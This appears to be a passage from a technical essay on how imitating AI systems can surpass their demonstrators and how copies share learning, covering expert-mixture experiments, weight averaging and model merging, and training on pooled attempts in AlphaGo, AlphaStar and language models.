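- **Skill denoising** cancels the scattered mistakes of people who all answer the same questions, as in the chess study.
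- **Skill selection** gives each question the answer of the people who know that subject.
- **Skill generalization** combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.

The researchers tested each in an invented world of about 25,000 entities, linked by 54,500 facts such as who governs a place or where someone died. They copied the network of facts from part of Wikidata, a public database, but replaced the real names with fictional ones so that a language model couldn't have read the answers before. Simulated experts each believed some of the true facts and held false beliefs about others. These experts wrote short paragraphs about the entities. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on the paragraphs, then tested whether it completed sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is" with the true answer.

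In the denoising experiments, each expert knew an equal number of randomly chosen facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts, a version of GPT-2 answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly. About 20 experts would agree on the truth about any given fact, while the other 80 scattered their errors over many wrong answers. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

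Denoising can therefore take an imitator past its best demonstrator and towards knowing everything that any of them knows. It can't take the imitator further, because the winning answer is always one that people already gave. The experiment also guarantees that the experts' errors are independent, but human advisers who learned from the same outdated textbook would repeat the same wrong answer.

### Specialists who write about what they know

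Selection can work even when most people are wrong about a subject, as long as those who are right write about it more. Suppose a farm tax specialist answers 90 per cent of farm questions correctly but only 30 per cent of divorce questions, and a divorce specialist has the opposite record. On an even mix of questions, each is right 60 per cent of the time. If each writes 80 per cent of the letters in their own field, an imitator at temperature 1 is right on

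0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

of questions in both fields. It beats both specialists without any change of temperature. If they wrote equally often about everything, it would be right 60 per cent of the time and beat neither.

Abreu and colleagues prove a general condition that is necessary, but not sufficient, for an imitator at temperature 1 to beat both of two experts. On average over the test questions, the expert who is better at a question must also write about it more often. More precisely, if *r*ₐ and *r*_b are the two experts' expected scores on a question and *g*ₐ and *g*_b are the chances that each of them supplied the training answer, then the average of (*r*ₐ − *r*_b)(*g*ₐ − *g*_b) must be above zero.

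In their experiment, they divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and gave each expert strengths in different areas. A parameter α controlled how closely experts kept to what they knew. An expert with accuracy *s* in an area wrote down each fact they came across there with probability

α*s* + (1 − α).

At α = 1, an expert who was right about 1 per cent of the facts in an area wrote down only 1 per cent of them. At α = 0.8, the same expert wrote down nearly 21 per cent, almost all wrong. The model became more accurate as α rose. With enough experts and a high enough α, it was almost perfectly accurate, even though no expert knew more than 10 per cent of the facts, or more than 1 per cent in some runs.

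Selection can give a model everything known by any of the individuals it imitates. This is the most plausible explanation for much of the breadth of ordinary chatbots, since lawyers write more about law than chemists do. Selection works least well on subjects that many people write about confidently but know little about.

### Combining what different people know

Generalization is the hardest of the three, and the only one that can let a model answer questions that none of the people it imitates could answer. For example, one adviser might know who owns an estate, and another might know where that person is resident for tax purposes. Neither adviser could give the tax residence of the estate's owner, but a model that imitates both might.

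Abreu and colleagues gave each simulated expert a single subject area. They trained a larger language model, with a billion weights, on the experts' facts and up to 80,000 worked combinations of two facts from the same area. They then asked the model for combinations of facts from different areas, which no expert could have known.

The model had learned the single facts almost perfectly, but it answered only 34 per cent of the combined questions correctly. Guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored about 20 per cent. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of worked combinations in the training data. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised accuracy from 34 to 37 per cent, while rewording the combinations made no difference.

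By the paper's theoretical argument, an ideal learner should do better. Memorising every combination takes one entry per combination, while chaining single facts takes one entry per fact plus a fixed amount of space for the chaining rule. A learner that prefers simpler solutions should therefore start chaining once combinations outnumber facts by enough to make up for the rule. The experiment had 80,000 combinations and 54,500 facts, which should have been enough unless the rule is large, yet most answers were still wrong. Real networks evidently have a weaker or messier preference for simplicity than the ideal learner.

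Accuracy rose above 60 per cent when the researchers trained the model to write down the intermediate fact before answering. They point out that this turns generalization into selection, because the model now answers two questions, each of which some expert could have answered. The distinction matters less for the individual bound, because no single simulated expert could give the final answer either way.

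The step beyond what the experts knew between them was also small, because two experts could have found any of these answers by talking for a minute. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover skill discovery, meaning new abilities that go beyond denoising, selecting or combining existing ones.

### Evidence from other language models and from theory

Outside these invented worlds, the evidence from language models is indirect. Zhang and colleagues also tested several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion weights, on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved their answers. This supports the idea that low temperature removes errors, but it doesn't show transcendence, because nobody measured how well the people who wrote the models' training text would have answered.

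Real annotators, the people who label training data, also differ in skill. For language models, *REALM* (2026) estimates each annotator's expertise from a record of who supplied which label, without knowing which labels are correct. It treats each label as a mixture of the best answer and a uniformly random guess, and gives more weight to annotators who seem to guess less. This could provide some of the benefit of selection even when experts don't keep to their own fields. Like denoising, though, it relies on errors being random, so if most annotators share a misconception, the few who know better appear to be guessing.

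Theoretical work on much simpler models suggests examining the errors that remain after a student has learned from its supervisors, rather than the supervisors' own mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study linear models that learn from several imperfect supervisors. They show that a supervisor's value depends on these remaining errors, and that comparing the supervisors' raw errors can be badly misleading. For example, one supervisor might overvalue barns and another stables. Their mistakes never concern the same building, so they look independent. But a student that can't tell barns from stables learns from both to overvalue farm buildings, and the errors add up instead of cancelling.

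A student model's limitations can also help it. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses a linear student trained on a single noisy teacher's outputs. If the student copies the teacher's strong patterns but is too weak to learn the faint ones, which are mostly noise, it can be more accurate than the teacher. An imitator may therefore avoid some errors by failing to learn them, but it is unclear how much of this carries over to large language models trained on human writing.

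### What the copies themselves add

None of these imitators learned from its own copies. The chess models' weights stayed fixed while they played Stockfish, and the language models learned only from the simulated experts. Any advantage they had over their demonstrators was therefore already there when training ended.

Running more copies would not have helped much. If a thousand copies of a chess imitator each picked a move at temperature 1 and then voted, they would nearly always choose the move that a single copy picks at a temperature near zero. The vote would only repeat a count of the demonstrators' opinions that the weights already contain. To find a better move, the copies would need information beyond those opinions, such as which of their own games they won.

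A system can therefore outperform every individual it imitates as soon as it starts work, but only if its demonstrators are good enough and differ in the right ways.

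## Experiments with averaging the weights of separate copies

When copies of a model work on different cases, each can learn something that wasn't in any training data. Averaging the copies' weights is the method behind Hinton's picture of a thousand students who each take one course and all end up knowing every course. Engineers have averaged separately trained networks for at least a decade. How well this works depends mostly on how long the copies train apart and how much their lessons overlap.

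### One step, ten steps, a hundred steps

The standard formula comes from federated averaging, a method for training on data that stays on people's phones, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A server sends the current weights *w* to *K* copies. Copy *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *n* examples and has an average error *F*ₖ on them. It takes a step of gradient descent,

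*w*ₖ = *w* − η∇*F*ₖ(*w*),

where ∇*F*ₖ is the slope of its error and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. It may take many such steps on its own data before it reports back. The server then replaces *w* with

(*n*₁/*n*)*w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*)*w*₂ + … + (*n*_K/*n*)*w*_K

and starts another round. If all the copies hold the same number of examples, this is the plain mean.

Averaging the copies' weights after every training step gives the same result as training a single model on all the data. A model with one weight is enough to show how the results differ when the copies train for longer between averages. Suppose copy A's error is *w*², which is lowest at 0, and copy B's is 9(*w* − 1)², which is lowest at 1. Their mean error has slope 10*w* − 9, so the best shared value is 0.9. This is closer to B's best value because B's error rises nine times as steeply.

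Both copies start at 0 with a learning rate of 0.01. A is already at its best value and stays there. B's slope is −18, so B moves to 0.18, and the average is 0.09. A single model trained on both sets of data would have a slope of −9 and also move to 0.09.

If instead each copy trains until it stops improving, A finishes at 0 and B at 1. Their average is 0.5, where the mean error is 1.25, compared with 0.45 at the best value. More rounds don't help, because A returns to 0 and B to 1 wherever the server starts them. With the same learning rate, less extreme schedules settle in between, at about 0.83 when the copies average every 10 steps and about 0.54 when they average every 100 steps.

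The plain average ignores how much each copy's error would rise if its value changed. Weighting the two values by the steepness of the errors gives (1 × 0 + 9 × 1)/10 = 0.9, the right answer. Some merging methods do this approximately for real networks, but they need extra calculations for every copy. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) leaves them out for that reason. A smaller learning rate also helps. At 0.001, averaging every 10 steps settles at about 0.89.

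### Federated averaging in practice

Real networks have millions of weights or more, and nothing in theory guarantees that averaging the weights of two good networks produces another good one. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of small networks that read handwritten digits. Each network trained on its own 600 images until it was starting to overfit them. The researchers then measured the error at 50 points along the straight line through the two sets of weights. The midpoint had much lower error than either network when both had started from the same weights, but points in the middle had far higher error than either when they had started from different random weights.

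Later researchers, including Jonathan Frankle and colleagues in 2020, studied this property as linear mode connectivity, which means that the error stays low all along the line between two networks' weights. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that networks fine-tuned from one starting point often stay in the same wide, flat basin of low error, and their midpoint is in it too. Copies of a deployed model have this advantage because they all start from the same weights.

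McMahan and colleagues then counted how many rounds of communication the copies needed to reach a target accuracy, comparing copies that averaged their weights after every step with copies that trained for longer between averages. The tasks were reading digits and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. For the Shakespeare task, each of 1,146 copies had either a random share of the text or the lines of one speaking role.

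| Task | Data each copy held | Rounds, one step each | Rounds, best longer schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random sample | 626 | 18 |
| Digits | Mostly two digits | 483 | 173 |
| Shakespeare | Random sample | 2,488 | 192 |
| Shakespeare | One speaking role | 3,906 | 41 |

Longer local training reduced the number of rounds needed in all four cases, but least when each copy had seen only two digits. With some schedules, though, those copies needed about twice as many rounds as copies that averaged after every step. On Shakespeare, averaging worked better when the copies had different data. This surprised the researchers, who suspect that much of the benefit came from a few roles with a great many lines. When the Shakespeare copies trained for very long stretches between averages, accuracy levelled off or training broke down.

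Federated averaging reduces the communication needed for training. On a third task, recognising small colour photographs, it made about as much progress per batch of examples as ordinary training did, so pooling did not help the copies learn more from each example.

### Language models that synchronise rarely

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is the modern descendant of this method. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that it raised the number of steps between averages into the hundreds and matched ordinary training with up to eight copies. DiLoCo also changed how the average is used. The server computes how far the copies moved on average since the last synchronisation, treats that movement as a slope, and takes its own step with momentum, so movement in a consistent direction builds up from round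 to round.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how splitting training across copies affects a model's loss. They trained models of many sizes with one, two, four or eight copies, which synchronised every 30 steps. Models of the same size got the same total amount of text, so each of eight copies read an eighth of it. The figures below are losses, which measure error in predicting the next word fragment.

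| Weights in the model | One copy | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

Eight copies did 4 per cent worse than one at the smallest model size and 1.5 per cent worse at 2.4 billion weights. At the larger sizes, DiLoCo beat ordinary training both with two copies, the result Charles and colleagues emphasise, and with one. A single copy has nothing to average, so the gain comes from the momentum step. In their fitted formula, the loss rises by about 0.8 per cent each time the number of copies doubles. Extrapolated far beyond the tested range to 1,000 copies, the formula gives a loss about 8 per cent higher than with one copy.

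How rarely the copies can synchronise is less settled. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps and found that larger models tolerated long intervals better. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the opposite trend with intervals of 1,000 steps, which did little harm to a model with 160 million weights but noticeably hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The experiments used different data and tuning, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but it isn't safe to assume that larger models can always synchronise less often.

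The timing of synchronisation matters as well as its frequency. *AutoLoCo* (2026) reports a test in which eight copies trained for 50,000 steps. Ordinary DiLoCo synchronised 100 times and reached a loss of 2.802, while a schedule that adapted to the state of training synchronised 73 times and reached a slightly lower loss of 2.784.

Each copy in the *AutoLoCo* test processed about 65 million word fragments in the 500 steps between synchronisations. An AI tax adviser whose cases averaged 10,000 fragments would need 6,500 cases to match that, so averaging once a month might be often enough. The comparison is rough because the right interval depends on how far the copies' weights drift apart, and repeated fine-tuning on a few unusual cases can move them a long way.

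The copies can also train at different speeds. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let eight groups of chips train at their own pace. They divided the weights into 24 parts and synchronised each part every 24 steps with whichever groups were ready. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion word fragments, averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. The method also worked at 9 billion weights.

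In a smaller run on a mixture of fast and slow chips, the server updated the shared weights as soon as any one group sent its changes, so it usually had only that group's changes to work with. The image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly so that more groups could join each update brought the score back to 37.0.

The main limitation of this work for pooling is that all the copies read random samples of the same text. Because they are all learning roughly the same thing, they rarely pull the weights in very different directions. DiLoCo shows that a company could spread one training run over several distant data centres and lose little performance, but it provides much less evidence about pooling copies that have each spent a month on a different subject, such as farms, divorces or Slovenian pensions.

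### Merging specialists

Experiments on model merging come closer to that case. Engineers fine-tune copies separately, often on different subjects, and combine them once at the end.

The easiest version is the model soup, a term from 2022 work by Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues. Engineers fine-tune one model several times on the same task with different settings, then average the resulting weights. According to Hess and colleagues, the averaged model is usually more accurate than any of the separate runs and takes no more computation to run. But because every copy was trained on the same task, averaging removes the quirks of individual runs without adding knowledge of a new subject.

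Task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues proposed, is meant to add subjects. Write *w*₀ for the original weights and τᵢ for the change that specialist *i*'s training made to them. The merged model is

*w*₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N).

Setting λ to 1/*N* gives the plain average. A larger λ keeps more of each specialist's changes, but it also enlarges any errors those changes cause in the other specialists' subjects. If one specialist raised a weight by 0.002 and another lowered it by 0.002, the changes cancel for any λ, and the merged model loses both. Researchers call such conflicts interference. A method called TIES tries to reduce interference by discarding the smallest changes, choosing for each weight the direction with the larger total, and averaging only the changes in that direction.

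Interference is less of a problem in larger models. Yadav and colleagues ran 384 merging experiments on versions of Google's PaLM-2 with 1 billion to 64 billion weights, combining two to eight specialists in tasks such as summarising and answering questions. Larger models were consistently easier to merge, and more of them could be combined successfully. Models already trained to follow instructions also merged better than those without that training. When the researchers merged eight large specialists, the result often did better on unfamiliar kinds of task than a single model trained on all eight specialists' data. At the largest sizes, the choice of merging method made little difference.

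Adding more specialists soon brings little benefit. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models from specialists in nine subjects: five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming. The base models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. For a given size, the average loss after merging *k* specialists closely followed

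*L* + *A*/(*k* + *b*),

where *L* is a floor that no number of specialists gets below, *A* is the size of the possible improvement and *b* is a small correction. Larger models had lower floors. If *b* is zero, merging five specialists already achieves 80 per cent of the improvement over one specialist that any number could bring.

The theory behind the formula counts against the idea that copies could take a thousand different courses and then be merged into one model that knows them all. Wang and colleagues treat each specialist's weight change as a random draw from a population of possible changes. The average of *k* draws varies around the population's mean, and this variation adds to the error but shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*. With many specialists, the merged model therefore approaches the base model plus the average change, which makes it a typical specialist rather than a model that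 knows everything its specialists knew.

That limit can still be a good model, because specialists have a lot in common. Wang and colleagues' specialists all learned from solutions written by the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and probably picked up the same problem-solving habits. Their loss is also averaged over many combinations of specialists and, in the mixed-subject tests, over all nine subjects, so it can fall even while a merged model gets worse at the geometry that one of its specialists had mastered.

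*Learning Not To Interfere* (2026), which reports the best recent result, does test merged models on each specialist's own subject. It describes merging five specialists, in following instructions, programming, mathematics, safety and languages, after first adapting them so that they combine better. On a scale where 100 means matching the specialists at their own subjects, the best merged models averaged 102.9 for a Llama model and 104.6 for a Gemma model. The best Gemma merge beat all five specialists, each in its own field. A merged model can therefore be slightly better than every specialist it combines, at least when there are five of them and they have been adapted for merging.

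Merging works less well when the models have less in common. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, 2025) tested merged models on sixteen benchmarks, using twelve fine-tuned versions of each of four base models, with purposes that overlapped or even conflicted. Methods designed to reduce interference typically brought no notable improvement over the base model. A thousand AI tax advisers would fall somewhere between the models in these two studies. They would share a training recipe, but one tax office might accept a claim that another rejects, and the advisers would then learn conflicting lessons.

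### Facts that only one copy knows

These benchmarks mostly measure skills, such as programming or summarising, that many different examples can teach. A fact that only one copy has seen is harder to preserve. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) tested this in *Fuse to Forget* by fine-tuning three copies of GPT-2, a small language model, on 3,000 news articles each. All three copies saw the same 1,000 articles, and the other 2,000 were different for each copy. The researchers then scored how well each model had memorised the articles. The original GPT-2 was set at 1.00, and lower scores mean more memorisation.

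| Model | Articles only one copy saw | Articles all three saw |
|---|---|---|
| A single copy, on its own articles | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Average of the three copies | about 0.66 | 0.24 |
| One model trained on everything | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The averaged model retained the shared articles almost as well as the copies did, but on this scale it lost more than half of what each copy had learned alone. The model trained on everything kept much more of it. However, the averaged model predicted unfamiliar articles better than any of the three copies, though not as well as the original GPT-2.

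Another of Zaman and colleagues' experiments suggests that averaging tends to preserve what the copies share and lose what only one of them learned, even when that is a skill rather than a fact. They trained six copies of BERT, an older language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Each copy also learned a private rule about artificial words inserted into some of the reviews, for example that the order of two such words decides the answer. A rule like this is a small skill, because it applies to reviews the model has never seen. The averaged model judged ordinary reviews slightly better than the separate copies did, but its accuracy on the private rules was close to chance. When two copies had learned the same rule, averaging them mostly preserved it.

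Whether a lesson survives averaging therefore seems to depend more on how many copies learned it than on whether it is a fact or a skill. Skills usually survive because many copies practise them, while a fact that only one copy saw, such as the outcome of one farmer's appeal, is likely to be lost.

Hess and colleagues found the same pattern in image recognition. They added a small patch to the corner of each picture that revealed the answer, using coloured patches for one copy and patterns of grey noise for the other. Each copy learned to read its own patches almost perfectly, but averaging the two quickly destroyed that ability while leaving ordinary recognition intact. Averaging earlier and later versions of a single model that had learned the two kinds of patch in turn preserved more of it. An owner could therefore train one model on each copy's cases in sequence, but would lose the speed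 of training in parallel.

All of these models were small. Larger models merge more easily, so they may also keep more of what only one copy knew, but nobody has shown how much more. *MergeBench* (2025) reports that merged models tend to retain more of the base model's general knowledge, probably because merging methods limit how far the weights move from their starting point. That limit also makes it harder to add new facts to the merged model.

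### A thousand students, one course each

In Hinton's story, the students keep sharing weights throughout their studies, whereas most merging experiments combine the copies only once. The closest test of the story is the digit experiment, in which most copies were trained on only two of the ten digits. After 173 rounds of averaging, the shared model recognised all ten with 99 per cent accuracy.

But each digit had about twenty students. If a thousand courses have one student each, repeated averaging can still spread a lesson, though slowly. Suppose one copy's cases require changing a weight from 0 to 1, and the other 999 copies' cases don't affect it. Even if that copy moves the weight to 1 in every round, averaging covers only a thousandth of the remaining distance each time, so it takes about 2,300 rounds to cover 90 per cent of the original distance. The copy also has to keep its old cases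 and study them again every round. If the other copies' cases pull the weight back towards 0, even gently, it may never get close to 1.

The server could speed this up by giving that copy's changes more weight, but it would first have to identify which copy had learned something worth spreading. The extra weight would also spread that copy's mistakes. If the owner can gather the records in one place, training a single model on all of them avoids the dilution, as it largely did with the news articles. Averaging makes more sense when the records have to stay where they are, as with confidential tax files, or when many copies are learning much the same thing.

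## Experiments with training one model on many copies' attempts

If a firm can collect the records of its thousand AI tax advisers in one place, it doesn't need to average any weights. Its engineers can run a loop:

1. The copies attempt tasks, and the firm saves each attempt as a trajectory.
2. A selection signal, such as the tax office accepting a return, marks the good attempts.
3. The engineers train one model on the marked trajectories, usually starting from the weights the copies already have.
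4. The new model replaces every copy, and the loop starts again.

### Training on everything the copies write

Suppose the engineers leave out the selection signal and train the model on all of its copies' work. Write *p*ᵢ for the probability the model gives to answer *i*. Training on an answer pushes the weights in the direction that makes the answer more likely, which is the slope of log *p*ᵢ. Copies running at temperature 1 produce answer *i* a fraction *p*ᵢ of the time, so the average push is

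Σ *p*ᵢ ∇log *p*ᵢ = Σ ∇*p*ᵢ = ∇(Σ *p*ᵢ) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. Each answer pulls the weights its own way and the pulls cancel. If the copies run at a lower temperature, they over-represent their favourite answers, and training on those makes the model more and more sure of what it already thought most likely.

Defenders of pooling imagine a million copies that each gather a week of experience, which the developer uses to train the next model, much as one human generation teaches another. The sceptics who doubt that a frozen model can keep learning also doubt this loop, because they think a model doesn't get smarter by training on its own words. They say it might help for a while if each copy thought about a problem for a long time and the engineers trained only on its final write-up. But some write-ups would contain mistakes, and training would make the model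 confident in them, which would lead to more mistakes. Over many rounds the model would get worse, whereas human mathematicians built their subject without software to check their proofs.

One reply, from the calculation above, is that engineers who train on a large and faithful sample of the model's answers should expect almost no change, good or bad. The damage comes from sampling at low temperatures, or from taking large training steps on a few answers. A more important reply is that the engineers don't have to train on unchecked work. A copy that files a return, runs an experiment or asks a human reviewer gets back information that wasn't in its weights, and the engineers can use it to throw out mistakes before training.

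This reply works for tax returns, where the tax office eventually responds, but less well for the sceptics' own example, because no outside authority tells a mathematician which new definitions will be useful. The experiments in this section don't test that kind of work, since they all use games or puzzles with checkable answers.

### One success in a thousand attempts

Suppose a single attempt at some difficult task succeeds with probability 0.001. A copy that tries ten times has about a 1 per cent chance of ever succeeding. If 1,000 copies each try ten times, the chance of at least one success is

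1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995,

and on average there will be ten. Training on those ten can give every copy a skill that any one of them would probably never have found alone.

How fast the skill spreads depends on how much more often the good method succeeds than the others. Suppose the copies use a good method in one attempt out of 1,000 and it always works, while their other methods work one time in 100, by luck. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 10 succeed because of the good method and about 100 because of luck. A model that imitates the successes exactly will use the good method 9 per cent of the time. A second round of attempts and imitation raises this to 91 per cent, and a third to 99.9 per cent. Each round multiplies the odds of using the method by the ratio of the success rates, which here is 100. If the good method were only 1.1 times as likely to succeed as the others, reaching 99.9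 per cent would take about 145 rounds.

The selection signal must also be very accurate when successes are rare. If only 10 of 10,000 attempts succeed and the checker wrongly passes one failure in 1,000, it passes about 10 failures along with the 10 successes. About half of the training data is then failed attempts, even though the checker is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

More copies can't help with a task that no copy ever gets right. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 10,000 attempts will include a success only about 1 per cent of the time. But once the copies have mastered an easier task, their chance on the hard one may rise to one in 1,000, and the next round can then produce successes to train on.

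### AlphaGo

Two game-playing systems from Google DeepMind first learned to imitate people, then improved by pooling the results of their own games. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a network for AlphaGo to predict the next move in 160,000 online games between strong human players (*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, 2016). After about three weeks of training, it predicted 57 per cent of the moves in positions it hadn't seen.

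A second network started with a copy of the imitator's weights and played against earlier versions of itself. In one day it played 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, and its weights were updated once per batch using all 128 games. The new network beat the imitator in more than 80 per cent of their games. It also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, although it chose its moves without looking ahead. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi.

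The day of self-play improved the network less than these percentages suggest. On Silver and colleagues' rating scale, a player who wins 79 per cent of games is about 230 points stronger than its opponent, roughly one amateur rank. The imitator alone was rated 1517, while Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional, was rated 2908. After a day of pooled self-play, the network was still more than 1,000 points below him.

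AlphaGo made up most of the difference by search, which means trying out many possible continuations before each move.

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation network alone | 1517 |
| Search, using only what it learned from human games | 2416 |
| The same search with a value network | 2890 |
| The full system on many machines | 3140 |

The value network estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, which is more games than any human could play. Its training took another week. Search had already added 899 points to the imitator without any self-play, and this pooled experience added another 474.

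The full system beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. A system that started by copying people passed the best of them within months, but pooled experience was only part of the reason. The original imitator was better at suggesting moves during the search than the stronger network from self-play. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a wider variety of promising moves.

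### AlphaStar

AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players build up an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate 971,000 games by players in the top 22 per cent. Further training on 16,000 games won by much stronger players raised its win rate against the game's toughest built-in opponent from 87 to 96 per cent in one type of match.

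The imitator's average rating was 3,699, above 84 per cent of ranked human players. The last stage of its training used games won by players rated above 6,200. Selecting these games helped, but the imitator was still much weaker than the players who won them.

AlphaStar then trained in a league of twelve learning agents, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the others. Copies of each agent played 16,000 matches at once and sent the results to one central learner, which updated that agent's weights. The copies collected the new weights every ten seconds.

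| Stage | Position among ranked human players |
|---|---|
| After imitation | Top 16 per cent |
| After 27 days in the league | Top 0.5 per cent |
| After 44 days in the league | Top 0.15 per cent |

AlphaStar's final average rating was about 6,050. Vinyals and colleagues compared it with about 90,000 active players on the European server, and roughly 135 of them still ranked above it. Six weeks of pooling had taken AlphaStar from the level of a good amateur to Grandmaster, the top league, but not past the best human.

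DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes an earlier version that came closer. After 14 days of league training, it beat Grzegorz Komincz, one of the world's strongest professionals, 5–0. It could see its own units and all visible enemy units across the whole map, while Komincz had to move a camera. He beat a prototype that also had to move a camera, though it had trained for only seven days.

During those 14 days, each agent experienced up to 200 years of play. StarCraft had been on sale for only 20 years, so no human opponent could have had more than a tenth of that experience. The agents learned very slowly per game, but pooling experience from games run in parallel made up for this in two weeks.

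AlphaStar's human data remained important long after the imitation stage. In a smaller version of the experiment, Vinyals and colleagues compared agents on an internal rating scale:

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator's choices | 1,400 |
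| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The penalty made the agents much stronger. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units plays worse when it first tries aircraft, so training on wins alone soon teaches it to avoid them. The penalty pulls it towards human play, so it keeps using aircraft long enough to learn to use them well.

Penalising a pooled system for straying from human behaviour may not keep it at human level, because a system can play in a recognisably human way and still beat nearly everyone. AlphaStar began as an imitator that played like a good amateur, and such a penalty helped it reach Grandmaster. After losing to it, Komincz said he had seen "a very human style of gameplay".

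Games are an unusually easy setting for the loop because the rules mark every attempt as a win or a loss, automatically and without errors, and the copies give each other opponents who keep getting better. An AI giving tax advice would have neither advantage. Neither system was compared with copies that learned alone, so the results show what the whole method can do but not how much sharing contributed.

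### Language models that share their attempts

Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) test sharing more directly in *Sharing is Caring*, using a method they call SAPO. They ran eight copies of a small language model (half a billion weights) on nine kinds of puzzle that a program could check, such as simplifying fractions. In each round, every copy trained on eight questions, with eight attempted answers to each. In the control run, each copy produced all the answers itself. In the other runs, it took some of the questions and their answers from the other copies. Each copy kept its own weights throughout.

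| Own questions | Questions from other copies | Total reward over 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 |

Sharing half the questions raised the total reward by 94 per cent, even though each copy answered only half as many questions itself. The copies' highest rewards during training also rose, so sharing did more than give them a faster start.

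But part of the gain may have come from choosing better questions. The training rule scores each answer against the other answers to the same question, so a copy learns nothing when all eight are right or all eight are wrong. Copies that shared could discard such questions from the common pool before choosing what to train on, while the control copies had to use whatever they had produced. A control group that could also discard these questions would show how much of the 94 per cent came from sharing itself.

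Some of what spread between the copies was also basic. At first the researchers gave a separate reward for writing answers in the format the checker expected. They soon dropped it because once one copy got the format right, the others picked it up almost immediately. This is an example of pooling, but the copies were sharing a formatting rule rather than mathematics.

Sharing too much made training unstable. The copies that took six of their eight questions from other copies repeatedly improved and then forgot what they had learned. Amico and colleagues suggest that good copies were learning from worse copies' answers, and that the pool got poorer because each copy added little to it.

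In a later open trial, thousands of volunteers ran models on their own computers. After about 175 rounds, the same small model did better with sharing than without it, but a newer and stronger model of similar size did equally well either way. The volunteers' models sampled shared attempts at random, without filtering out the uninformative ones. Better filtering might have helped the stronger model, or that model might have had less to learn from the others.

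### Sharing while the attempts are still running

Copies can learn from an attempt before it ends. In *DPEPO*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act in up to four identical text-based worlds at once. A model looking for a candle can check three shelves at once, one in each world, and then use what it saw in all of them. An attempt counts as a success if the model reaches the goal in any of the worlds. This is a single agent acting in several worlds rather than a group of copies, but it shows how useful attempts can be to each other when information is shared without delay.

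The best model, with 7 billion weights, succeeded at 98.2 per cent of household tasks and 61.4 per cent of elementary science tasks. The strongest earlier method in the comparison, which worked in one world at a time, reached 91.6 and 47.5 per cent.

The model had most of this ability before reinforcement learning began. After imitating several hundred example trajectories, it already scored 95.7 per cent on household tasks and 58.9 per cent on science tasks. Reinforcement learning then cut its failure rate on household tasks from 4.3 to 1.8 per cent, but made much less difference to the science tasks.

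The researchers had already selected examples by success in the imitation stage, at least for the household tasks. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the examples by following five trajectories that people had prepared, and the researchers kept the successful ones for those tasks. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier version, succeeded at only 77.5 per cent of household tasks when it worked in one world at a time. The student may therefore have outperformed its teacher by copying only the teacher's successes. But the student also had more worlds to work in, and the comparison doesn't include DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that wrote its examples.

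Zhang and colleagues also gave an older method the same number of tries, but as separate attempts that shared no information. Their own method had a higher success rate at every number they tested. This suggests that four connected attempts work better than four isolated ones, although differences in the models' training could explain some of the gap.

### Tasks that nobody can repeat

Zhang and colleagues admit that their method is hard to use where nobody can make several identical copies of the environment. An engineer can open the same web page in a hundred browsers, but 1,000 household robots work in 1,000 different kitchens, where they can't undo mistakes such as breaking a plate.

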